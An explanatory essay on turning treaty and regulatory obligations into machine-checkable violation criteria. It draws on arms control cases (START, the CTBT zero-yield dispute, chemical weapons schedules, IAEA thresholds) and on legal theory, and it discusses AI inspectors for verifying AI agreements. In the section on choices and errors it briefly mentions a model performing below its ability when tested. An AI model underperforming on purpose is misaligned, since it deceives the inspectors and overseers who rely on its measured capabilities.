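# Translating treaty and regulatory rules into machine-checkable violation criteria

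## From treaty text to violation criterion

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A regulation binds companies and individuals under the law of one state, or of a union of states such as the EU. Both consist largely of obligations, which are statements that require or forbid something. To decide whether anyone broke an obligation, an inspector needs both the text and a violation criterion, which is a test that takes evidence, such as a count of missiles or the logs of a data centre, and returns a verdict. Turning an obligation into a violation criterion is called encoding, and the result is also called an encoding.

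People currently carry out treaty inspections. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, distinguishes treaties under which states inspect each other, treaties that create an inspecting organisation, and treaties that borrow inspectors from an existing one. Two-party treaties rely on mutual inspection in 95% of cases. Treaties with many parties use institutional inspectors in 47.4% of cases, roughly ten times the two-party rate.

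Human inspectors see more than they need to, whoever sends them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a monitor checking whether a training run on a large cluster of AI chips stayed under a limit. The monitor may also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and which facilities do national-security work. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes the engineering task as separating evidence of compliance from secret information.

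Nuclear negotiators worked on the same task in the 1990s. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed a measuring system behind an "information barrier". Inspectors could confirm key characteristics of weapons-grade material without access to the sensitive data. An AI inspector is an AI system that examines a party's activity and reports only breaches of agreed rules. It would also work behind a barrier, but would be far more flexible than the measuring system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) suggests that AI-enabled methods could classify computing workloads or test models without leaking sensitive data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions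 that the idea still depends on favourable advances in AI.

### The chain from text to verdict

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes arms control verification as the parties' effort to determine whether observed behaviour is consistent with the restrictions they agreed to. This takes five steps: text, interpretation, criterion, measurement and verdict.

START I, the US-Soviet treaty of 1991, is an example. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. The negotiators worried mainly about a surprise attack, so the criterion covered weapons ready for delivery. It left out warheads in storage, because nobody could use them in such an attack. Mayhew and colleagues explain that treaties of this family mainly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and reached the number of warheads only through agreed counting rules. A 74-page protocol set out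 the rules for counting and inspection, and inspectors compared what they found with what each side had declared. The resulting criterion was narrower than the broad aim of limiting nuclear weapons, but both governments had agreed to what it left out.

Meaning can also be lost without anyone agreeing to it. Interpreting a passage that supports several readings requires choosing one, which is awkward where negotiators wanted several. Mayhew and colleagues note that negotiators sometimes left verification procedures deliberately ambiguous. Turning the interpretation into a criterion then replaces what the parties cared about with something observable. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even robust proof that a developer used fewer than X operations to train a model does not show whether that limit addresses the danger that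 motivated it.

Measurement then adds instrument error, and the verdict turns graded evidence into a yes or a no. How much doubt to tolerate in the verdict is a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected a judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The confidence threshold above which an AI inspector reports a breach reflects the same kind of judgement.

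### The Vienna rules

The commentary *Article 31 General rule of interpretation* observes that every legal text needs interpreting, because nobody can apply a rule without some understanding of its scope. For treaties, Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), known as the Vienna rules, prescribe the method. The reader must interpret the treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The reader must also take account of later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and of later practice that establishes such agreement. A term carries a special meaning if the parties intended one.

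Preparatory work, meaning the drafts and records of the negotiation, is a supplementary means of interpretation. It can confirm a reading, or determine one where the other means leave the text ambiguous or obscure or lead to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Under Article 33, each authentic text of a multilingual treaty has equal authority unless the parties agreed otherwise.

The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, explains how the elements of treaty interpretation relate in its conclusions, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). The rules of Articles 31 and 32 are also customary law, so they apply to states that never joined the Convention. Interpretation is a "single combined operation", and no formula fixes the weight of each element. Two competent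 lawyers can therefore follow the rules faithfully and reach different interpretations. Later agreement or practice by the parties can narrow or widen the range of possible interpretations, and the parties are presumed to intend to interpret the treaty, not amend it.

A criterion's legal weight therefore depends on who writes it. If all the parties adopt one together, it may well count as a later agreement on how to apply the treaty. A criterion that a contractor writes alone has no such standing, because the conduct of non-state actors does not count as practice under these rules. That conduct may still help in assessing what the parties did. It is also unclear whether a model can follow the Vienna rules. *Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes AI agents that refuse to breach a designated treaty, finds no clear way to check this as long as people cannot trust a model's stated reasoning or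 assume that it reasons as they do.

### Two clauses, one hard and one easier

The invented clause "no party shall train an AI system for offensive cyber operations" is hard to turn into a violation criterion in three places, even though it sounds firm.

"Offensive" is vague because it has no clear boundary. Wiping the computers of another country's power company is offensive, but breaking into a criminal gang's server to shut it down may or may not be. "For" makes the obligation depend on purpose, so one of two identical training runs could violate it while the other complies, because the people behind them wanted different things. The subject matter is also dual-use, since a model that learns to find software flaws is useful both to engineers who repair them and to intruders who exploit them.

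Real drafters have faced the same problem. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, part of a draft treaty on AI, handles hard cases by embedding auditors in selected high-risk organisations, including projects "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". Baker and colleagues instead restate possible rules as measurable properties of models, data and code. To limit frontier models specialised for military purposes, they suggest restrictions on data, such as the use of weapons data, but concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. A similar rule for the invented clause might restrict working attack code in the training data, but it would have the same weakness.

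Daley's reference case is instead a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. It would require each party to declare in advance any AI training run above a specified amount of computation on covered chips, and would prohibit any such run unless the party declares it and submits it to monitoring. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records, which a jointly governed secretariat would compare with chip inventories and other monitoring. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

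This duty contains no adjective like "offensive" and does not depend on motives. A cluster with both commercial and military uses causes less difficulty, because a large run must be declared whatever its purpose. The duty still requires some interpretation. Daley asks how the parties should add up the computation in a run distributed across several sites, and the text as he states it does not settle that. The larger drawback is that the clause regulates the amount of computation, which is a warning sign, but not capability itself.

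### Choices and errors

When a criterion gives a verdict that a party thinks wrong, the fault can lie in different places.

An interpretive choice picks one defensible reading over another. One lawyer could argue that "for" in the invented clause refers to the developer's actual aim, as shown in contracts and internal documents. Another could argue that it must cover any system plainly suited to attack, because otherwise a party could escape the ban by writing nothing down, which would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Whoever writes the criterion has to choose one reading, and a party that holds the other will have a legal disagreement that debugging can't resolve.

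An encoding error is a reading that no competent lawyer would defend. For example, a program for Daley's agreement might add up the computation of every chip in a building, even though the text rules out counting chips that aren't covered. Or a test for the invented clause might check for cyberattacks and ignore training, even though the clause forbids only training.

A measurement error makes the evidence unreliable but does not change the criterion. For example, a faulty meter may give too low a reading for a run, someone may falsify a log, or a model may perform below its ability when tested.

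The parties have to resolve interpretive choices, the test's developers can correct encoding errors, and whoever runs the instruments has to fix measurement errors. But people can dispute whether something is an interpretive choice or an encoding error, and a government that dislikes a reading has an incentive to call it an encoding error. Daley expects something similar with compute limits, where some technical challenges will expose real defects and others will be attempts to kill the agreement, disguised as engineering requirements.

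### Four forms of criterion

A criterion can be a number, a list, a program, or a plain-language instruction that a model applies. New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty, set a numerical limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The table gives one possible criterion of each kind for the invented clause. A criterion is over-inclusive if it catches conduct the obligation allows, and under-inclusive if it misses conduct the obligation forbids.

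| Form | Possible criterion: report a training run if... | Over-inclusion | Under-inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | the model scores above a set mark on a test of breaking into computers | a tool that finds flaws so that engineers can fix them | a weaker model for attacks on poorly protected targets |
| List | the training data contain any item on an agreed list of attack software | a virus scanner that learns to recognise that software | attack methods newer than the list |
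| Program | the logs show a military cyber unit as client and working attack code in the data | a military unit that trains a model to defend its own network | the same work through a civilian contractor |
| Plain-language instruction | a model answers yes to "Did this party train the system for offensive cyber operations?" | depends on how the model reads "for" and "offensive" | depends on the same reading |

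The number, the list and the program all settle how the rule is interpreted before any inspection takes place, so their errors are fairly easy to predict and the parties can argue about them during the negotiation. The plain-language instruction postpones that interpretation until the model is applied to the evidence, although it looks like the most faithful of the four encodings because it keeps the treaty's own words.

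### Why a bare verdict leans so heavily on the criterion

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) offers an everyday parallel. An employer needs to know whether a worker is "fit to work at heights". An occupational physician reviews the medical records, and the employer learns the answer without seeing them. Cryptographers can give such arrangements a strong guarantee with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. In outline, the claim is that there exists some confidential data *w* for which a checking procedure *D*, applied to public information *x* and to *w*, returns 1:

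there exists *w* such that *D*(*x*, *w*) = 1

The guarantee applies only to *D*. If *D* misinterprets "fit", the proof is still sound, but the worker may fall anyway. In a treaty, *D* is the violation criterion, and cryptography does not affect whether it matches the obligation.

A report that contains only "violation" or "no violation" carries at most one bit of information, so its readers can't tell whether a false alarm stems from a contestable reading of "offensive" or from a broken meter. Under the older treaties, the two sides could take such a dispute to a standing commission, but a one-bit report would give the commission little to discuss. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the 2019 collapse of the INF Treaty, which had banned a whole class of land-based missiles, in no small part to the parties' failure to make full use of their commission.

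*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) illustrates this with a prototype. One language model, the auditor, reads a party's private files and may answer questions only with true, false, unsure or error. The auditor is designed to run in a sealed computing environment, but the tests emulated the secure hardware. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a budget of 40 questions can leak no more than 80 bits, too few to reveal a 256-bit key. A second model, working for the party that wants the check, breaks a broad question into narrow ones and summarizes the replies. It never receives the auditor's reasons.

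Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers. The system answered no every time Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper and asked whether the code implemented it. Three other questions were about the code alone: whether it seemed complete, tested and able to compile, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Eighteen of these answers changed when Rowstron swapped the paper, even though the code stayed the same. Rowstron thinks these were the borderline cases, which is plausible, but treaty disputes would start over borderline cases. In another test, the system responded to a question about whether some code would compile by noting that Python is interpreted, not compiled. Rowstron concludes that auditors' questions need careful wording, and advises people to read the detailed verdict rather than rely on the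 single word at the end.

The prototype keeps the auditor's reasons in a log that only the inspected party can unlock. A falsely accused party can open the log and contest the interpretation behind the accusation, but a party that is mistakenly cleared has every reason to keep it locked. The breaches that a criterion misses are therefore the least likely to be discovered.

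## Vague terms, bright-line rules and broad standards

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined an ordinance that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The ordinance plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where the words don't settle the answer and an official has to choose. Lawyers have debated the example ever since, and it is useful for testing the terms that matter for encoding.

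A term is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. "Vehicle" can mean anything that carries people or goods, or only something with a motor. A horse-drawn cart is a vehicle in the broad sense but not the narrow one.

A term is vague if it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. Suppose the town council settles on "motor vehicle" as the meaning. The term stops applying somewhere between a delivery van and a child's battery-powered car, and learning more about motors won't show where. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that a word can be both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a reader who settles on emotional harm will still meet borderline cases.

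Open texture is the possibility that a term clear in all foreseen cases becomes unclear in an unforeseen one. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in *Verifiability* (1945). He imagined a substance that passes all of chemists' reliable tests for gold but also emits a new kind of radiation. Chemists would have to decide whether to call it gold, because nobody had used the word with such a case in mind. Waismann described open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and thought that more exact rules could remove vagueness but not open texture. Hart borrowed the term in *The Concept of Law* (1961) and applied it more loosely, to ordinary borderline cases as well.

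A council in 1958 could have defined "vehicle" in a park rule by wheels and engines to everyone's satisfaction, but a park keeper could not sensibly use that definition to classify a four-legged robot that carries a passenger. A program that counts wheels would return "no vehicle" for the robot without marking that answer as a guess. Drafters can remove an ambiguity by choosing a meaning and reduce vagueness by drawing a line, but open texture remains in whatever they write.

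The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same year with a case from the core. Some residents want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Others find it ugly and invoke the ordinance. The truck is a vehicle on any definition, yet most people doubt that the ordinance applies to it. Fuller concluded that readers interpret even clear words by asking what the rule is for.

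Fuller's other example, an ordinance against sleeping in railway stations, is even more relevant to machine checking. A passenger nods off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep. A sleep detector would report the passenger and clear the man with the pillow. Treaty law gives Fuller some support, since the Vienna rules make object and purpose part of the general rule of interpretation.

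### Agreements that depend on an unclear word

Negotiators sometimes want a term to stay unclear. UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, called for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has no "the" before "territories", so Israel could read it as some of the territories and Arab governments could read it as all of them. The resolution would probably have failed if it had specified "some" or "all". Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, and treaty negotiators use it too.

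Leaving a term vague makes sense when the parties care more about the cases they agree on than the one they dispute, since it lets them put off an argument they may never need to have. Encoding the rule ends the delay, because a program has to take one branch or the other when it reaches the disputed term. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "coalition fracture" when someone fixes the meaning of a term whose openness had let people with different aims work together. They list it among the risks of ambiguity collapse, in which a model returns a single reading of a term that has several legitimate ones. Their paper is conceptual, so it gives examples of the problem but doesn't estimate how often it occurs.

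### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 obliges each party "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but it does not define a nuclear explosion. It has a binding annex of parameters for automatically screening recorded events, listed in the State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, but these parameters do not define the offence.

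According to the State Department's *Article I*, the United States deliberately omitted a technical definition because it decided at the outset that one was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. The negotiators relied on broad wording instead. The words "any other nuclear explosion" prevent a state from claiming that a weapons test is civil engineering, and the article names no environments, so nobody can claim that one was left out. The negotiators also rejected a ban on preparing for a test because they thought such a ban was unnecessary, too difficult to define and too costly to verify.

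Governments fill the gap with the "zero yield" reading. When an atomic nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Let *k* be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After *g* generations, an initial number *N* of fissions leads to

*N* × *k*^*g*

fissions in the latest generation. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies out, and physicists call it subcritical. If *k* is above 1 it grows, and they call it supercritical. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, reports the negotiators' understanding that the treaty prohibits explosions that produce a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. A laboratory may therefore crush plutonium with ordinary explosives as long as *k* stays below 1, even though some nuclei split and release energy. "Zero yield" rules out explosions of every size, but permits some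 release of nuclear energy.

The one-line rule "report if *k* > 1" would wrongly report some experiments that the treaty allows. The State Department's list of allowed activities includes experiments with fast burst reactors, which go supercritical for an instant by design. A limit on energy would not separate allowed from forbidden activities either. The list also includes laser fusion, and in December 2022 a laser shot at the US National Ignition Facility released 3.15 megajoules, as much as about three quarters of a kilogram of TNT and more than some of the tiny weapon tests that the ban covers. The American argument for laser fusion, which dates from 1975, is that a vessel contains the energy without being destroyed. The criterion therefore still needs some notion of an explosion alongside *k*, which makes it vague again.

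The legal weight of the zero-yield reading is also debatable. In *The CTBT at 30*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, considers the scope of the ban well established and quotes China's chief negotiator, who declared in March 1996 that the future treaty would prohibit any test explosion "without any threshold". The State Department has collected similar statements from the other four nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A critic in The Daily Signal objected in 2011 that the treaty itself never defines what it bans.

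Both arguments have merit. Five governments cannot make an agreement on behalf of 188 signatories. Under the Vienna rules, their statements count mainly as part of the negotiating record, which can be used to settle the meaning of ambiguous text. The Chinese statement also supports Kimball only in part, because it excludes any size below which an explosion would be legal but does not define an explosion.

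American accusations have tested the reading since 2019, when the US Defense Intelligence Agency announced that Russia had conducted tests that "created nuclear yield", a phrase that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* describes as vague. A subcritical experiment also releases a little nuclear energy, so the phrase alone does not establish a breach. In 2020 a US report raised concerns about China's adherence to the "zero yield" standard but did not find a violation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The first compliance report under President Biden repeated the charge against Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

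The dispute became much sharper on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, far below the roughly 500 tons of TNT at which it can reliably identify a test. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that could fit an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

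DiNanno also alleged that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Engineers have muffled explosions in salt by a factor of 70, but Liang cites an estimate of only 20 to 40 for hard rock like that at China's test site. A 300-ton explosion in rock would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons.

A test of hundreds of tons would breach the treaty under any reading, so this part of the dispute is about measurement. The alleged preparations would not breach it under the State Department's own reading of Article I. The definition does matter, however, if the 2020 event was an experiment just above criticality, a possibility Liang considers.

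No court or inspectorate can settle the matter. The treaty is not in force because nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, so nobody can demand an on-site inspection. Rusten explains that signatories such as China, Russia and the United States still have a legal duty not to act against its object and purpose. President Trump has threatened since October 2025 to resume testing "on an equal basis". His energy secretary later ruled out nuclear explosions, but Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw, quoted by Newsday, said that "equal basis" presumes a response to a prior standard, and pointed to China and Russia for that standard. On that reading, a state could loosen the rule for itself by making an unproven accusation.

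In public, the governments still endorse the test ban. In May 2026, the United States, Britain and France called for measures to ensure that nuclear-weapon states keep to a zero-yield standard. In October, China's disarmament ambassador told the UN that nobody must challenge the consensus against testing (Xinhua, *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field*, 2026). That month, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) described an American push for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites.

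Kimball and Rusten both recommend placing neutron detectors at test sites to show whether an experiment produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. That would give the parties a shared criterion for the smallest tests, where they need one most. Rusten also wants the United States, Russia and China to discuss how each interprets its promise not to test, which suggests that they may still understand the same terms differently.

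### Rules and the reasons behind them

Drafters who want to avoid such disputes can write a bright-line rule, whose content they fix in advance, instead of a standard such as "reasonable", whose content is settled when someone applies it. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained why bright-line rules go wrong even when everyone understands them. A restaurant might ban dogs because they tend to annoy customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it also keeps out well-behaved dogs, and under-inclusive because it admits badly behaved customers. Any rule that uses an easily observed fact as a sign of trouble will have both faults, because the two don't always occur together.

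The zero-yield ban follows the same pattern. One of its purposes is to hinder the development of new weapons. Kimball cites a 2002 US National Academy of Sciences study suggesting that tests below 10 tons have little or no value for designing new warheads, especially for countries with long testing experience. The ban still prohibits those tests, but it allows computer simulation, which helps the same countries maintain their arsenals.

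Schauer compared a rule with its underlying reason, whereas the designer of an AI inspector compares a criterion with the obligation. Errors in the criterion can add to errors in the rule. For example, a badly chosen alarm level on a neutron detector would cause mistakes beyond those that arise because the ban doesn't perfectly match its reason.

Schauer nevertheless defended following rules that sometimes give bad results. On this view the memorial truck falls under the park ordinance, and the remaining question is whether a park keeper should be able to make an exception. Someone who trusts the keeper's judgement will say yes. States that sign arms control agreements usually distrust each other's judgement, and perhaps the inspector's, so they have reason to accept a rule that is wrong in a few known ways. The argument weakens as the mistakes become more serious, and it doesn't help with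 cases the drafters never imagined.

### The price of precision

Louis Kaplow, an American economist and lawyer, treated the choice as a question of cost in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule costs more to write, because the drafters have to work out its content beforehand. A standard costs more to apply, because people have to work out the content each time. Let *F* be the extra cost of drafting the rule, *s* the saving each time someone applies it, and *n* the number of applications. The rule is cheaper if

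*F* < *n* × *s*

and the break-even number of applications is *F*/*s*.

In an invented example, a precise definition of "offensive cyber operations" costs $40 million more to negotiate than keeping the vague wording. Resolving a case costs $2 million under the vague wording and $400,000 under the definition, a saving of $1.6 million, so the definition pays for itself after 25 cases. If the parties expect ten cases in the life of the treaty, the vague wording costs less overall. An AI inspector that checks 500 sites every month makes 6,000 checks a year. If each check costs as much as a case, the definition would pay for itself within two days.

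But AI would also change the prices. If a model can apply the vague wording for $50 and the precise definition for $10, the definition saves only $40 a check and takes a million checks, or about 167 years, to break even. Lower application costs therefore favour standards, as long as the only cost of applying them is the work involved.

Errors also change the break-even point. Suppose the vague wording leads to one additional false accusation in every 10,000 checks, and each one does $10 million of damage. That adds $1,000 to the average cost of a check, and the definition breaks even after six and a half years. If the definition produced more errors than the vague wording, the cost of those extra errors would count against the definition instead. Kaplow counted the work of people who need to know the law before they act, as well as that of courts, so *n* should include every laboratory that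 asks its lawyers whether a project is allowed.

The inequality fits treaties less well than traffic law. Kaplow compared total costs to society, but a government negotiates with its own costs in mind, and one that benefits from an unclear term has little interest in paying to clarify it. If the parties could sign only because the term was unclear, spending more on drafting would not produce a precise version they would all accept.

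### A command for every case

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, law professors in Chicago and Toronto, argued in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that technology will remove the need to choose. Their reasoning has roughly these steps:

1. Lawmakers accept crude rules because tailoring the law to every situation in advance costs too much. They accept uncertain standards because crude rules make too many mistakes.
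2. Prediction technology makes it cheap to work out in advance what a standard would require in a particular situation.
3. Communication technology can deliver the answer to a person in time to act on it.
4. Lawmakers can therefore state a general goal and let machines turn it into precise commands, which Casey and Niblett call microdirectives.
5. People who receive such commands get the accuracy of a standard and the certainty of a rule, so lawmakers will stop relying on either of the older forms.

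For example, a speed limit sign can show a fixed number, which is too low on an empty road and too high in fog. The law can instead require drivers to go at a reasonable speed, but then they have to guess what is reasonable. A microdirective would show a speed on the dashboard specific to the driver, road and weather. In Kaplow's terms, Casey and Niblett expect *F* to fall almost to zero even for very detailed law.

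A machine that predicts how judges would rule will reproduce their past mistakes, and it needs a supply of past rulings. Traffic courts have issued millions, but no tribunal has ever decided what counts as a nuclear explosion under the CTBT. If the machine instead predicts which command will best serve the law's goal, lawmakers must state that goal exactly and say how much delay they would accept for a given gain in safety, as Casey and Niblett acknowledge. A legislature can settle such questions by a vote, but treaty parties who deliberately left a term unclear did so because they could not agree on it.

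Waismann's point also counts against the second step. A predictor trained on familiar vehicles has no past practice to go on when the walking robot arrives at the park gate, yet it will still issue a command. Defenders can fairly reply that a human official would have to guess too. But Hart's official, unlike the predictor, knows that the case is new and can be asked to justify the choice.

A further objection is that treaties rest on consent. A legislature can change traffic law without asking each driver, but a state is bound by what it agreed to, and a state that agreed to a goal in 2026 may reject a command that a retrained model derives from it in 2030. The argument is strongest for frequent, similar decisions with quick feedback, which describes road traffic much better than arms control.

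### Two chemical weapons treaties

There is little evidence on how this drafting choice works in treaties. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) provides some from an experiment and two case histories. Canfil distinguishes vagueness from generality, the breadth of a category. "Vehicle", for example, is more general than "horse-drawn carriage". A town that banned only horse-drawn carriages in 1885 would have had no rule against the motor cars that appeared a year later. Canfil claims that vague words lead readers to disagree about whether the law covers new technology, while general words lead them to agree that it does.

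For the experiment, Canfil recruited 450 people with legal training, mostly advanced students and recent graduates of American law schools, through a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. They advised on a fictional treaty that limits each country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites. Canfil randomly varied whether the satellite was familiar or followed a new kind of orbit, whether the treaty's definition was specific or imprecise, and whether the client was a neutral registry or the government that had invented the satellite. For example, the specific definition referred to a "planetary barycenter", meaning a centre of mass tied to a planet, and the imprecise one to a "gravitational centerpoint".

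Participants who read the specific text generally restricted the familiar satellite but were reluctant to restrict the new one, with an estimated effect of −4.8 on a seven-point scale. Those who read the imprecise text leaned towards restricting both. The client's identity did not significantly affect their conclusions (−0.27), but it changed their arguments. Advisers to the registry relied on plain meaning, and advisers to the government wrote more about credibility.

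The design supports the finding about specific text better than the finding about generality. The imprecise treaty contained two general provisions and two vague ones, and no group read a text with only one of these features, so the experiment can't show directly which feature caused the effect. The absence of a client effect is less surprising given that contestants wrote for judges who rewarded clear and logical argument, and their jobs didn't depend on pleasing a minister.

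Canfil's case histories compare the Geneva Protocol of 1925 with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The Protocol has fewer than 350 words and condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and analogous materials. In 1965 the public learned that American and South Vietnamese forces were using powerful new forms of tear gas in combat. Critics invoked the Protocol, which the United States had signed but never ratified. A review for President Nixon in 1969 concluded that opinion probably favoured the broad reading, which covered tear gas. President Ford renounced tear gas in war, and the United States joined the Protocol in 1975.

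Canfil counts this as a success for general wording. Washington did come under pressure, but agreement on what the wording meant was incomplete. Ford renounced only the first use of tear gas, as a matter of national policy and with exceptions for defensive uses that save lives. The United States continued to maintain that the Protocol did not cover tear gas. The wording had also caused trouble much earlier, because the equally authentic French text has "similaires" where the English has "other", and a gas can be "other" without being similar to poison gas.

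The Convention is about 400 times as long and includes a schedule of named chemicals. That schedule did not contain the novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret. In March 2018 someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The member states then spent more than a year negotiating additions to the schedule, which took effect in June 2020.

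The negotiators were arguing about over- and under-inclusion. Canfil reports that the proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands would have covered at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, many of them not very toxic. Russia's narrower version of the same chemical families would have covered seven. Two months after the compromise took effect, an attacker poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still not on the list.

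Canfil wrongly concludes that other states could not allege a violation in 2018 because the agent was unlisted, and this error undermines the comparison. The Convention bans any toxic chemical held for a hostile purpose, whether or not a schedule names it, and the British government accused Russia of breaching the Convention. Canfil also reports that the Skripals died, but both survived. The amendment was also a smaller change than it sounds, since the members used a simplified procedure for technical changes to the annexes.

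The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general ban with a list of specific chemicals, and only the list became outdated. A checker built from the list alone would have missed the agent used in Salisbury and later the one used on Navalny, although the treaty banned both.

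## Numeric thresholds that stand in for qualitative duties

A numeric threshold can gradually stop serving its purpose, as the schedule of chemicals did. A proxy threshold is a measurable number used in place of a quality that nobody can measure directly. For example, legislators want voters to be mature, so most countries let people vote at 18.

People who argue about the voting age may disagree about where to set it, how well age tracks maturity, or how precisely officials can establish someone's age. These are separate questions. Neither a more accurate birth certificate nor a voting age of 21 would make age a better guide to maturity. People in arms control disputes tend to confuse the equivalent questions because the measuring instruments are poorer and the thresholds are often negotiated.

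### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to keep them from secretly diverting material from power stations to bombs. The standard inspection agreement sets the objective of "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but defines neither phrase. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts how the IAEA asked an advisory group of technical experts to define them. In 1977, after several years of work, the group supplied numbers, which it described as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not requirements.

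Those numbers are still in use. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235. Below 20%, the threshold rises to 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the uranium further to use it in a weapon.

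Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium*, trace the 8 kg and 25 kg thresholds to a 1967 United Nations document. The figures represent the material needed for one bomb, including manufacturing losses. The IAEA knew that states with advanced techniques could build a bomb with less, but treated them as special cases. The 8 kg figure is nearly a third more than the 6.1 kg of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

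To define "timely", the experts estimated how long a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal parts for a bomb. They assumed the state had already built the workshops and tested everything else. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take 7 to 10 days, and pure compounds one to three weeks. Spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, because the state would first have to separate the plutonium chemically. Low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. By 2005 the corresponding detection goals were one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

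Cochran finds the one-month goal puzzling, since a state that diverted metal could finish its bomb parts three weeks before the deadline. Even a goal of ten days would leave too little time for the IAEA to report to its board and for the board to alert the UN Security Council.

The main criticism is that the quantities are too high. Cochran and Paine estimate that a state with little skill could get a one-kiloton explosion from 3 kg of plutonium, and a state with great skill from 1 kg. In 1951 the United States tested a device that contained only about 1 to 2 kg and yielded roughly a kiloton. Cochran and Paine therefore want the values cut about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. One defence of the higher figures is that they describe a beginner's first bomb. Cochran and Paine reply that the Nagasaki design would still have produced about a kiloton with a 3 kg core,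 so a beginner would not need advanced techniques. Their reply is strong, and US government practice supports it. The Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium, according to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025).

The IAEA keeps the higher value partly because lowering it would cost more. Moore explains that inspectors must visit often enough to prevent a state from diverting a significant quantity between visits, so halving the plutonium value would require about twice as many inspections. The agency is chronically short of money, which makes any change a political fight among its members. Moore also says that 8 kg was never meant as the minimum for a bomb, although people often describe it that way.

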